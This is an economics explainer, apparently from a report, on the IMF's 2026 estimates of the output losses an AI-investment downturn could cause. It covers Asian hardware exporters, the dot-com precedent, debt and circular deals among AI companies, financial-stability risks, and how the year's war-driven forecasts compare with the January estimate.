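The IMF has repeatedly underestimated how fast a few economies would grow. In the first quarter of 2026, Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat its growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent, compared with the IMF's forecast of 1.8. In October, the IMF again found the strongest growth in economies that supply AI hardware and don't depend too heavily on imported energy (Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026)). Growth could also fall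 short of forecasts by a similar amount.

Export figures overstate what each country would lose because they include the value of parts made elsewhere. If Taiwan exports a server for $100,000 and $40,000 of that pays for Korean memory and other foreign parts, Taiwan's own contribution, or value added, is $60,000. Cancelling the order would reduce output by $60,000 in Taiwan and by $40,000 among its foreign suppliers. In October 2026, the IMF therefore also used value added to examine how technology exports from Korea and Taiwan spill over to other economies.

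The same dollar loss is a larger share of a small economy's output. If foreign suppliers lose $126 billion, as in the example, and $20 billion of that is Taiwanese value added, Taiwan loses about 2 percent of its output. The same loss would be about 1 percent of Korea's output and less than half a percent of Japan's. Japan also sells chip-making machines and materials, so some of its losses would come later, when chip makers postpone new factories.

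Korea is also exposed to a fall in prices, because it is the leading producer of memory chips and their price has soared. If demand fell, Korean companies would probably sell fewer chips and get less for each one. Real GDP mostly leaves out price changes, but the lower prices would still reduce Korean profits, wages and tax revenue.

For countries outside the supply chain, the direct loss would be small. But Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned that an AI slowdown "would be felt across the world", according to The Express Tribune's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026). Asian exporters would cut their purchases of oil, metals and other goods. In most countries outside the supply chain, tighter credit would do more harm than lost orders.

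### What happened in the dot-com bust

The collapse of the internet boom in 2000–02 is the best historical test of these estimates. In the late 1990s, investors expected the internet to transform the economy, and companies spent heavily on computers, software and fibre-optic networks. Some also replaced their computers early because they feared older machines would fail when the date changed to 2000.

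The Nasdaq Composite, a share index full of technology companies, fell by 78 percent between its peak in March 2000 and October 2002. The broader S&P 500 fell by 49 percent. Many internet companies ran out of money, and telecoms companies found they had laid far more cable than anyone needed. Business spending on information-processing equipment and software fell from roughly 4.5 percent of US output in 2000 to just under 4 percent in 2002. Total business investment fell by about 2 percent in 2001 and 7 percent in 2002.

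Yet the US recession was one of the mildest on record. It lasted from March to November 2001, and output fell by less than 1 percent from its peak. The economy still grew by about 1 percent over the whole year, down from 4.1 percent in 2000. Households kept spending, Congress cut taxes and the housing market stayed strong. Starting in January 2001, the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate 11 times that year, from 6.5 to 1.75 percent, and had lowered it to 1 percent by June 2003.

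Parts of Asia did much worse. World semiconductor sales fell by about a third in 2001, and countries that had specialised in electronics lost a large part of their exports.

| Economy | Growth in 2000 | Growth in 2001 | Change in the dollar value of goods exports, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6% | −1% | −17% |
| Singapore | 9% | −1% | −12% |
| Malaysia | 9% | 1% | −10% |
| Korea | 9% | 5% | −13% |
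| Japan | 3% | Just above 0% | −16% |

Korea's exports fell as sharply as those of its neighbours, but its economy kept growing, helped by a boom in consumer credit. Other sources of demand can therefore protect an exporter for a while, though two years later many Korean households could not repay their credit-card debts.

The fall in US technology spending was worth a little over half a percent of output, about the same as the 30 percent cut in the worked example. The accounting would have given a US loss of perhaps 0.3 to 0.4 percent, since imports were less important then. But US growth slowed by about 3 points, and world growth fell from 4.8 to 2.5 percent. Not all of this was due to technology. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates before the crash, oil had become more expensive, the attacks of September 2001 disrupted travel and business, and 2000 had been an unusually good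 year. But companies in other industries also cut investment and ran down their inventories. The worked example leaves out these effects, so its result is best read as a minimum for a serious bust.

### Would it be worse today?

The pattern of 2001 would probably repeat in Asia, because Americans still buy the equipment and Asian factories still make much of it. The share of AI goods in world trade is rising so quickly that Taiwan and Korea could lose at least as much as they did then.

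There are also reasons to expect less damage. Unlike the internet start-ups of 1999, many of the companies spending most on AI earn large profits from other businesses, although they increasingly borrow to invest. Demand for the equipment also looks firmer. Much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the late 1990s was still unused when the crash came, whereas chips are scarce in 2026, and Knightley cites limited supply as a reason for their high prices. But scarcity does not prove that demand will last, because companies sometimes order more than they need when they fear running short, as they did with telecoms equipment in 2000.

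The United States is less able to absorb a fall in AI spending for two reasons. First, AI has supported investment that was otherwise weak. Business investment outside technology fell from a year earlier in six consecutive quarters up to early 2026, according to Knightley, and housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Second, the Federal Reserve would have less freedom to cut interest rates than in 2001. US inflation was about 2 percent then, but consumer prices in October 2026 were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier, and the strong economy could give the Fed more reason to raise rates (Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The IMF doesn't expect US core inflation to return to 2 percent until mid-2028, according to Xinhua.

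### Equipment that loses its use and workers who have to move

Some of the costs the IMF described in January would come more slowly. If customers don't come, a data centre full of new chips may go partly unused while the chips become outdated. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, describe AI as a technology in which each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, so companies have to keep buying to benefit.

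Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers and expects to use them for five years. If they sit idle for the first two, it loses $4 billion of their value. If rivals can then buy new chips that do the same work at half the cost, the remaining $6 billion of servers may be worth only $3 billion. Fibre-optic cable, by contrast, lasts for decades, and internet companies eventually used much of the cable left idle after the dot-com boom. The buildings and power connections of AI data centres could also be reused, but most of the money goes into the computers.

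Writing off the servers doesn't directly lower GDP, which counts production before subtracting wear and obsolescence. But it lowers the company's net worth, so lenders may charge it higher interest, and the country has less useful equipment for production in later years.

The short life of the chips could also limit the slump. If companies own $1 trillion of AI equipment that lasts five years, they have to spend about $200 billion a year just to replace it. As long as customers keep using AI, spending can't stay near zero for long, though it could still fall far below $700 billion.

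Workers would also take time to move to other jobs. Someone who designs cooling systems for data centres can't immediately become a nurse, and an electrician may have to leave a region where several data centres were being built. After the dot-com bust, US unemployment kept rising until June 2003, 19 months after the recession had ended. It reached 6.3 percent, up from about 4 percent before the crash. The area around San Jose, the centre of the technology industry, lost nearly a fifth of its jobs.

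Construction workers might find new jobs faster this time if lower interest rates revived house-building. Moving capital to other industries could be harder, because a server for training AI models has few other uses. Most of these losses would come after the first year, too late to appear in the IMF's figure for 2026.

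## Could debt and deals among AI companies make the loss larger?

Debt and deals among AI companies could push the loss above the IMF's estimate of 0.4 points. If an AI company can't repay its loans, its lenders lose money and may lend less to companies outside AI. The largest AI companies could absorb heavy losses, but some of their customers and partners could not. The rise in corporate spreads in Scenario A covers only some of these effects.

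### Why debt makes a fall in share prices worse

Suppose two companies each build a data centre for $10 billion and expect it to earn $1.5 billion a year after running costs. The first pays with its own money. The second borrows $8 billion for ten years at 8 percent, so it owes its lenders about $1.2 billion a year. Demand for AI then turns out lower than expected, and each data centre earns only $0.9 billion a year.

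Both companies' share prices fall. The first company earns less than it hoped but can pay all its bills, so its shareholders bear the whole loss. The second is $300 million short every year. It could sell new shares, but if its share price has halved, it would have to sell twice as many to raise the same amount. It could borrow more, but lenders charge more interest once a company's net worth has fallen. If it defaults in the first year and the lenders can sell the data centre for only $5 billion, they lose about $3 billion.

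Debt made the losses larger in the dot-com bust. Many internet start-ups had raised money by selling shares, so their shareholders took most of the losses. But telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay cable. When one of them, WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002, it owed more than $30 billion.

### From profits to borrowed money

Until recently, the companies that built most data centres had little need to borrow. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025), spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. Companies were still paying for much of this infrastructure with cash from their existing businesses, but their debts were rising quickly.

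Borrowing grew much faster in 2026. *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) put hyperscalers' share of investment-grade bond issuance at 10 percent, up from less than 1 percent two years earlier. Hyperscalers are the few companies that build and run the largest cloud data centres, and investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

The Bank of England has a slightly lower estimate. It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of the investment-grade total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The two institutions may be counting different companies or months. By either estimate, these bonds would equal more than 40 percent of the $700 billion that the five largest US technology companies may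 spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, though the two groups of companies aren't quite the same.

Chip makers and data-centre operators also issue bonds, and with these included, the AI industry is borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the United Kingdom. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that, according to the Bank of England, about $450 billion of AI debt had been issued in 2026 by the start of October.

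Companies also use leases and private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or bond markets. In a typical lease deal, a separate company called a special purpose vehicle borrows the money and owns the data centre. A hyperscaler promises to rent it for many years and may guarantee some of the debt. The loan appears in the vehicle's accounts, so the hyperscaler seems to owe less than if it had borrowed directly.

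In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at just over $4 trillion, equal to nearly six years of AI spending at the 2026 rate. The total includes debt already issued, leases, guarantees, backup facilities and promises to buy equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The companies expect to use most of what they have agreed to pay for, so the total is not an estimate of losses.

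A company can drop a project that it planned to fund from next year's profits, but it can't easily get out of a 15-year lease. Such commitments might therefore keep AI investment up for a while after demand weakens, which would make the eventual losses larger.

### How a circular deal works

In a circular deal, a company invests in its own customer. Microsoft, Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic announced one in November 2025:

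1. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion.
2. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
3. Azure provides this capacity with Nvidia chips, so some of Anthropic's money reaches Nvidia when Microsoft buys them.
4. Microsoft and Nvidia can now expect higher sales, which supports their share prices and makes it easier for them to invest again.

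Even if Microsoft and Nvidia invested the full $15 billion, Anthropic would have to get another $15 billion from its customers or other investors. If enough people pay to use its models, all three companies gain. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers for the same reason. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the demand for chips comes from people who pay for AI and how much from the suppliers' own money.

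IMF staff reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). The promised revenue is $450 billion more than the equity and debt combined, so AI companies will have to earn the difference from customers or raise it elsewhere. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that a handful of companies hold most of the financing and the revenue promises. The AI companies that received the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, and they are financially weaker than the hyperscalers.

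### One company's shortfall becomes another's loss

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer has promised to pay a cloud company $10 billion a year. The cloud company owns $5 billion of the developer's shares and has borrowed $20 billion to build data centres for the developer. The developer then sells less than expected and can pay only $6 billion.

| Who loses | What happens | Loss | Does it directly lower GDP? |
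|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The developer pays less | $4 billion a year | Only if computers sit idle |
| Cloud company | Its shares in the developer fall by 60% | $3 billion | No |
| Chip maker | The cloud company cancels part of its next order | $3 billion of sales | Yes |
| Lenders | The data-centre loans fall to 80 cents on the dollar | $4 billion | No |

A shortfall of $4 billion has caused losses of $14 billion. The losses overlap, since the cloud company's lower income is part of the reason the loans are worth less. Only the cancelled chips and any idle computers reduce output directly. The other losses reduce it if companies and lenders respond by investing or lending less.

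IMF staff call this "wrong-way risk". The cloud company's shares in the developer lose value just when its own sales fall, whereas an investor usually hopes that some assets will do well when others do badly. Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called the result a "triple whammy", presumably because an investor can lose on its shares, loans and sales at once.

### How long do AI chips last?

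When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, subtracting part of it from profit each year. Accountants call this depreciation. Suppose a company buys $12 billion of chips, which earn $5 billion a year before depreciation.

| Assumed working life | Depreciation per year | Reported profit per year | Value in the accounts after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
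| Six years | $2 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Three years | $4 billion | $1 billion | $0 |

The company has the same chips and cash in both cases. But if investors value it at 20 times its profit, the chips add $60 billion to its market value under the first assumption and $20 billion under the second. If the company assumes the chips will last six years and they become useless after three, it has to write off $6 billion at once, two thirds of the $9 billion in profit it has reported on them.

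Companies disagree about how long servers will last. In early 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. Nobody has yet used the newest AI chips for that long. While computing capacity is scarce, companies have good reason to keep old chips running on less demanding work. In a downturn they would have less reason to, so they would probably write off chips when profits were already falling.

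Depreciation doesn't change the cash a company has available to pay interest. But if chips securing a five-year loan become obsolete after three years, the lender may recover very little in a default.

### How losses could reach banks, funds and insurers

The IMF became more worried about these risks during 2026. In a box on financial stability in the January forecast update, IMF staff noted that some AI companies had high debts and that insuring against their default had become more expensive. They warned that circular deals make it harder to work out who owns AI companies and what they are worth. They also discussed the recent failures of Tricolor, a car lender, and First Brands, a maker of car parts. These failures exposed careless lending of a kind that had become more common as private credit grew.

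In April, IMF staff still thought a slowdown in AI investment would have a modest effect on financial stability, according to *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026). By October, they ranked a correction in AI assets among the three most prominent risks to the financial system, alongside cyberattacks and a jump in government bond yields.

Investors who have borrowed to buy shares could spread losses fastest. In October, IMF staff pointed to the growing debts of AI companies, and of hedge funds and ordinary investors who borrow to buy AI shares, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026). Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $200 million to buy $300 million of shares. If prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth $270 million and the fund has $70 million of its own left. If its lender limits its holdings to three times its own money,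 it can now hold only $210 million of shares and has to sell $60 million. When many funds do this at once, the result is a fire sale. Hedge funds' share positions, together with loans to investors for buying shares, now equal about 15 percent of advanced economies' GDP, according to Stan.

The Bank of England warned that such funds might also sell government bonds to raise cash, which would increase governments' borrowing costs. But other markets barely reacted in one week of November 2026, when companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds made that fall worse by reducing their borrowing.

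Banks lend to AI companies and to the funds that invest in them. In the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu did not present these shortfalls as the result of an AI crash. They considered the world's banks resilient overall but were concerned that the weaker ones are increasingly tied to investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system.

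Some banks are already trying to reduce their exposure. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered portfolios of AI loans to other investors (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The Spanish bank BBVA may do something similar with about €500 million of data-centre loans. Such deals protect the banks, but the investors who take on the risk could suffer the same losses.

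Insurers and pension funds might be among the buyers. They have been putting more money into assets that are hard to sell quickly, including private credit. They also use more derivatives, which can require them to produce cash at short notice when prices move against them. Many rely on the same asset managers, so they could try to sell the same assets at the same time.

Many private credit funds have promised to lend to certain companies whenever those companies ask. In a crisis, worried companies would ask for the money at once, and the funds might have none left for anyone else. In spring 2026, several large managers, including Blue Owl, Apollo and Blackstone, limited how much investors could withdraw from their private credit funds, according to The New Arab. IMF staff thought at the time that the damage could be contained.

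The Bank of England was also increasingly concerned about several problems occurring together. It raised this possibility in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which noted that investors were borrowing more to buy shares. The November edition (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market was now more likely to spread to others. High interest rates had also left some households and governments less able to cope with another shock.

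One of the Bank of England's newer worries was that Nvidia has promised financial support to other companies in the AI supply chain. These promises reassure lenders while Nvidia is doing well, but in a slump, several companies might need its help just when its own sales were falling.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that a sharp fall in the price of AI assets could cause a wider credit crunch, according to Fortune (2026).

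### The largest companies could absorb a lot

Supporters of the boom reply that Google, Microsoft and other large companies have plenty of money. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer of the rating agency Moody's, said in October that the large hyperscalers entered this cycle with ample cash, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *全球豪赌AI,国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026). IMF staff acknowledged that the companies at the centre of AI had been profitable so far, which makes their high share prices easier to justify, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称,AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026).

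Bond investors also distinguish between strong and weak borrowers. Hyperscalers can still sell huge amounts of investment-grade debt. CoreWeave, a much smaller company that rents out AI computing power, has bonds due in 2031 that recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18 percent, according to Faisal. Investors have already allowed for a considerable risk of default, so a default would surprise them less than if the bonds still traded at full price.

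The sums in the circular deals are also small compared with those in the 2008 financial crisis. If investors lost all $300 billion of their equity, the loss would equal 0.4 percent of the US stock market's January value. If every borrower defaulted on the $650 billion of debt and lenders recovered 60 percent, the lenders would lose $260 billion, or 0.8 percent of US output. In 2009, the IMF estimated losses of about $2.7 trillion on US loans and securities, almost a fifth of US output at the time. The 14 deals are only part of AI financing, but total losses would have to be many times larger than these to match that crisis.

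An AI slump could even make borrowing cheaper for some companies. The Bank of England thinks AI companies may be borrowing so much that they push up interest rates worldwide. If that borrowing stopped, investors would have more money for other companies' bonds, provided they were still willing to take risks.

These are good reasons to doubt that a fall in AI shares would by itself cause a banking crisis, but weaker reasons to expect no trouble at all. Sheth described the cash hyperscalers had at the start of the boom, and Stan reports that their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, is falling fast. Hyperscalers are also more exposed to weak borrowers than their credit ratings suggest, because they own shares in some of them, sell to them and guarantee some of the debt on data centres.

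The Bank of England seems to share this mixed view. It found that the UK financial system had been resilient. On the day it published its November warning, it set out measures to let UK banks hold slightly less capital.

### What the spread shock in Scenario A can represent

The 50 basis point rise in spreads in Scenario A would be a minor expense for hyperscalers. It would add about $1.5 billion of interest a year on $305 billion of new bonds, or 0.2 percent of what the largest companies spend on AI. The rise matters more as a sign that lenders have become cautious about companies in general.

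The same average increase could also describe a crisis concentrated in AI. If AI companies accounted for a tenth of corporate debt, their spreads rose by 320 basis points and everyone else's rose by 20, the average would be

0.1 × 320 + 0.9 × 20 = 50 basis points.

GIMF applies the same increase in borrowing costs to a whole region, so it would understate the harm to AI companies and overstate it for everyone else. The estimated total loss might still be about right if companies cut investment in proportion to the rise in their borrowing costs, but it would be too low if many AI companies stopped building altogether.

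| Effect of an AI downturn | Could the spread shock stand in for it? |
|---|---|
| Lenders lose money on AI and charge all companies more | Yes |
| Weak AI companies pay much more to borrow than others | Partly, as an average |
| Lenders refuse to lend to some companies at any price | Partly, if economists assume a large enough rise in spreads |
| Investors who have borrowed are forced to sell shares | No, though the separate fall in share prices could include it |
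| Hedge funds sell government bonds | No, and the January figure seems to exclude the layer with higher bond yields |
| A developer breaks its contract and its suppliers lose sales | No |
| Chips become obsolete early and leave less useful equipment | No |
| Banks lose so much that they stop lending to healthy companies | Only the result, and only with a larger rise in spreads |

Circular deals are the clearest omission from the IMF's estimate. A rise in spreads can increase the interest that the cloud company in the earlier example pays, but it doesn't account for the company losing the customer it built its data centres for.

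The assumed shock is also small compared with that of a severe crisis. Spreads on US investment-grade bonds rose from less than 100 basis points in early 2007 to more than 600 in December 2008. Doubling both the rise in spreads and the fall in share prices in Scenario A would lower world output by about 0.8 percent if the effects were proportional. Forced selling and defaults could make the loss larger.

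## Did the downturn happen in 2026?

The AI-related downturn did not happen in 2026. World growth is likely to fall short of the IMF's January forecast because of a war in the Middle East, but AI spending helped keep growth above 3 percent. AI shares fell sharply at times in the autumn, but the general tightening of credit in Scenario A did not follow, and companies kept building data centres. The year therefore provides almost no test of the 0.4-point estimate.

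### Four forecasts for the same year

| Forecast | World growth in 2026 | Main reason | When the IMF expected Gulf oil trade to be back to normal | Average oil price assumed for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3% | Technology investment, government support and easy credit made up for tariffs | No disruption expected | About $62 |
| April | 3.1% | War on Iran, expected to be short | Mid-2026 | $82 |
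| July | 3.0% | A longer war, partly offset by the AI boom | March 2027 | $89 |
| October | 3.1% | Stronger AI investment, despite an even longer disruption | October 2027 | $96 |

The war began on 28 February and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf that had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. IMF staff had been about to raise their growth forecast. Without the war, it would have been 3.4 percent, according to the April WEO (IMF (2026)). The war therefore took about 0.3 points off the forecast. The IMF puts the reduction at 0.2 points, and the difference is presumably due to rounding.

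In its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), the IMF lowered the forecast again. In October it raised the forecast by 0.1 points, even though the strait was still closed and the IMF expected it to stay closed until March 2027. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the increase mostly to investment in AI infrastructure, which improved the outlook for countries that build AI systems and even more for those that supply the hardware.

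The IMF also raised its estimate of growth in 2025, from 3.3 percent in January to 3.5 percent in October. The revision is relevant because the 0.4-point estimate is a loss in the level of output, which depends on growth in both years. In January, the IMF expected growth of 3.3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, which would have left output in 2026 about 6.7 percent higher than in 2024. Growth of 3.5 percent followed by 3.1 percent gives the same increase. On these numbers, world output is about what the IMF expected before the war. But some of the revision may come from new statistics rather than stronger activity, in which case the war did more damage than this comparison suggests.

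### What the war cost and what AI gave back

In October, the IMF estimated that closing the strait would have reduced world growth in 2026 by 0.9 points, to about 2.5 percent, if nobody had adjusted, according to Xinhua. But Gulf producers sent some oil by other routes, other countries produced more, and companies and governments used up their stocks. The world also needs less oil for each dollar of output than it once did. These factors reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

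Gulf producers pumped 13.8 million barrels of oil a day less in March to May than in the first two months of the year, according to the IMF. The world used about 4 million barrels a day more than it produced, and most of the difference came from storage. By October, the IMF was warning that oil stocks were getting low enough to cause sudden price rises.

In July, the IMF wrote that faster growth in technology spending "partly offset" the effects of the war. In October, its economists again described the AI boom as offsetting damage from expensive oil and gas, according to the Associated Press's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Neither account includes an estimate of AI's contribution to world growth.

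The IMF's other numbers allow a rough estimate of any additional boost from AI. The forecast before the war was 3.4 percent, and the closure of the strait lowered growth by 0.3 points. That gives 3.1 percent, the same as the October forecast, which leaves no room for an additional boost. Most likely, the pre-war forecast already included most of the boom, and the unexpected part offset other problems, such as higher long-term interest rates. Rounding could also hide a boost of about 0.1 points. AI was clearly supporting growth in 2026, but it probably did not add several tenths of a point beyond what the IMF already expected.

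AI's share of growth is hard to isolate, as the first quarter shows. The world economy grew at an annual rate of 3.0 percent, above the 2.7 percent IMF staff had forecast in April. Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat their forecasts by an average of 4.4 points, but they produce only about 4 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, so the extra growth there would add less than 0.2 points to world growth. China, whose economy is several times larger than all four combined, also beat expectations, growing at an annual rate of 8.1 percent. The IMF attributed this partly to high-tech manufacturing and exports, but also to public building projects that the government had started early.

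The World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient* also lists AI investment as one of several reasons growth held up, along with quick adjustment in energy markets and help from governments.

The two forces affected different countries. Although Korea depends heavily on energy from the Middle East, the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for the country from 1.9 percent in April to 3.3 percent in October (October figure from 后 (2026), *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*). Over the same six months, it cut its forecast for Saudi Arabia from 3.1 percent growth to a 3.3 percent contraction. The demand behind the AI boom is also concentrated in the United States and China, which account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, according to the Associated Press.

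### Share prices fell, but credit stayed easy

Markets had two bad periods in 2026. The first began after the start of the war and had little to do with AI. Investors worried about inflation, so bond yields rose and share prices fell. Financial conditions were tightest in early April, then eased. By July, corporate spreads were narrow by historical standards and share prices had recovered. More than 80 percent of S&P 500 companies had reported first-quarter profits above analysts' expectations. The stock market had become even more dependent on AI companies, and the markets with the most AI shares were outperforming the others.

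The second period was more like the correction the IMF had warned about. Chip makers' shares and AI-related bonds dropped in mid-October, and companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November before prices partly recovered. On 17 November, the S&P 500 was about 5 percent below its recent high. Borrowing became expensive for weaker AI companies such as CoreWeave, but the largest ones could still sell plenty of bonds.

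Judging from Baker's November calculation, US shares were still worth roughly $8 trillion more after these falls than when the IMF issued its warning. If Americans own 82 percent of that gain and spend 3 cents more for each dollar, they will eventually spend about $200 billion more a year. The wealth effect therefore probably still raised consumption over the full year.

The table compares 2026 with all of Scenario A, because some of the layers unrelated to AI did partly come true.

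| Part of Scenario A | What the IMF economists assumed | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Large permanent increases by the United States | By April, the average US tariff was about 5 points lower than the IMF had assumed in October 2025 |
| Inflation expectations | Higher for 2026 and 2027 | By May, forecasters expected more inflation in 2026 but only slightly more in 2027 |
| Government bond yields | Term premiums up by 100 basis points for ten years | Long-term yields rose, by different amounts in different countries |
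| Share prices | A modest decline, partly in AI shares | Temporary falls in spring and autumn, with the US market still worth more than in January |
| Corporate spreads | Up by 50 basis points in advanced economies and China and 100 in other emerging markets, for two years | Credit tightened for a few weeks in spring, and spreads were historically narrow by July |
| Investment | Lower, because borrowing costs more | AI investment grew quickly |
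| Demand for US assets | Lower for 20 years | The dollar rose somewhat when the war began, as investors looked for safety |

The fall in share prices came closest to matching the financial-conditions layer, from which the January figure seems to come. The economists never said how large a "modest decline" would be, so a 5 percent fall might count as one. But the fall began near the end of the year, and the higher borrowing costs behind most of the simulated loss lasted only weeks in 2026.

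Investment differed most clearly from the IMF's January scenario, since US companies' spending on AI equipment was still growing quickly in the third quarter. The IMF's July and October forecasts already included a moderation in the boom, so a gradual slowdown in AI spending would not be the downturn the IMF described in January.

### The same rise in spreads, in a war scenario

The IMF's April forecasts for a longer war can be used to check the January figure. In its "adverse" scenario, oil averages about $100 a barrel in 2026, people expect higher inflation, and investors become more cautious. Corporate spreads rise by the same amount as in Scenario A, and emerging-market governments also pay more to borrow.

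World growth falls by 0.8 points, to 2.5 percent, and higher energy prices cause more than half of the loss. Wider spreads, higher inflation expectations and governments' borrowing costs must therefore account for less than 0.4 points together. In the "severe" scenario, spreads rise twice as much, and tighter credit and inflation expectations reduce growth by 0.7 points in 2026. Halving that figure to match the smaller rise in spreads gives 0.35 points, which is also below 0.4.

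This suggests that the rise in spreads alone would reduce growth by less than the January figure. The fall in share prices in the January scenario could explain the difference, since the IMF did not list one among the shocks in either war scenario. Timing could also explain some of it. The oil shock in the war scenarios starts in the second quarter, and if the credit shock does too, it has only nine months to reduce output in 2026. But the IMF also assumed that central banks would focus on inflation and do less to support output, which should make the output losses larger. A figure of 0.4 points is still believable for the whole financial-conditions layer, but it doesn't look especially cautious.

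The October forecast assumes that oil will average $96 in 2026, about $4 less than in the adverse scenario, yet it puts growth 0.6 points higher. Easy credit is probably one reason, along with the adjustments in energy markets and the AI boom. The higher growth fits the idea that a lasting credit squeeze would have slowed the economy considerably, but nobody can tell from one year how much each factor contributed.

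### Why growth near 3 percent doesn't settle the question

The January estimate of a 0.4-point cut applies only if share prices fall and credit tightens as in the scenario. Credit did not tighten for long, so growth of 3.1 percent can't show whether the estimate was accurate. The IMF gave no probability for a crash, so the absence of one doesn't show that it was wrong to warn of it.

The IMF's later forecasts for 2026 resemble its January estimate only by coincidence, because the IMF attributed the weaker growth mainly to the war. Subtracting 0.4 points from the January forecast of 3.3 percent gives 2.9 percent, close to the July forecast of 3.0 percent. In October, the IMF expected growth to slow by exactly 0.4 points, from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026, but that drop is measured from the previous year, while the January estimate was measured from a baseline forecast.

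If the AI downturn had happened as well, a rough guess for growth in 2026 would be

3.4 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 2.7 percent,

starting from the pre-war forecast and subtracting the cost of the closed strait and the January figure. Growth of 2.7 percent would still not have proved the IMF right. A war that did slightly more damage, combined with an AI downturn that did slightly less, would give the same result. Economists would have needed a model to separate the two, and the estimates of growth themselves keep changing. The 0.2-point revision to growth in 2025 is already half as large as the effect they would be trying to measure.

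The autumn falls also came too late to affect 2026 much. If US shares stayed 5 percent lower, American shareholders would eventually cut their spending by about 0.3 percent of US output a year, or 0.04 percent of world output, based on the calculation used earlier for a 20 percent fall. Only about six weeks of 2026 remained after 17 November, so the loss that year would be around 0.005 percent of world output, which is too small to see in the data.

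A larger correction starting at the end of 2026 would mostly lower growth in 2027, which the IMF forecasts at 3.4 percent. That forecast depends on the strait reopening in March. If the strait stayed closed, a fall in AI investment would remove some of what had supported the world economy through the energy shock. Central banks would also have less room to respond, since the IMF expects consumer prices worldwide to rise by 4.7 percent in 2026, and several had already started raising interest rates by July.

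## What did the IMF find when it modelled an AI downturn directly in October 2026?

In October 2026, the IMF estimated that an AI downturn would leave world output 1.1 percent below baseline by 2028, and US output 1.8 percent below. Its January estimate was a loss of 0.4 percent in 2026. The new scenario begins with disappointment about AI itself, includes a bigger fall in share prices and covers a longer period, so the larger figure is not a revised estimate of the same event.

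### Three possible paths for AI

The estimate comes from Box 1.2 of the October 2026 WEO, *Resilience Under Strain, Urgent Choices*, where IMF staff assess the risks to their baseline. They simulated three paths for the AI boom, in which AI quickly raises world productivity, shortages hold the boom back, or investors lose confidence. The IMF stressed that the downturn is not a forecast and did not indicate which path was most likely, according to 凤凰AI研究院, a Chinese outlet relaying a Wall Street Journal report. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, gave results for all three alongside an interview with Deniz Igan, head of the IMF's world economic studies.

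If AI pays off quickly, total factor productivity rises by 0.8 percent over ten years, with two thirds of the gain in the first five. Total factor productivity is how much the world produces from a given amount of labour and capital. World output is 0.6 percent above baseline by 2029 and nearly 1 percent above in the long run. Inflation stays moderate because companies can produce more as customers buy more.

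IMF economists assumed the same 0.8 percent in the favourable scenario of October 2025, where AI eventually raised world output by 1.4 percent. The gain may be smaller this time because the baseline already includes more of the boom. It is also far smaller than the gain of about 5 percent implied by Georgieva's statement in October that AI could add about half a point a year to world growth over the next decade.

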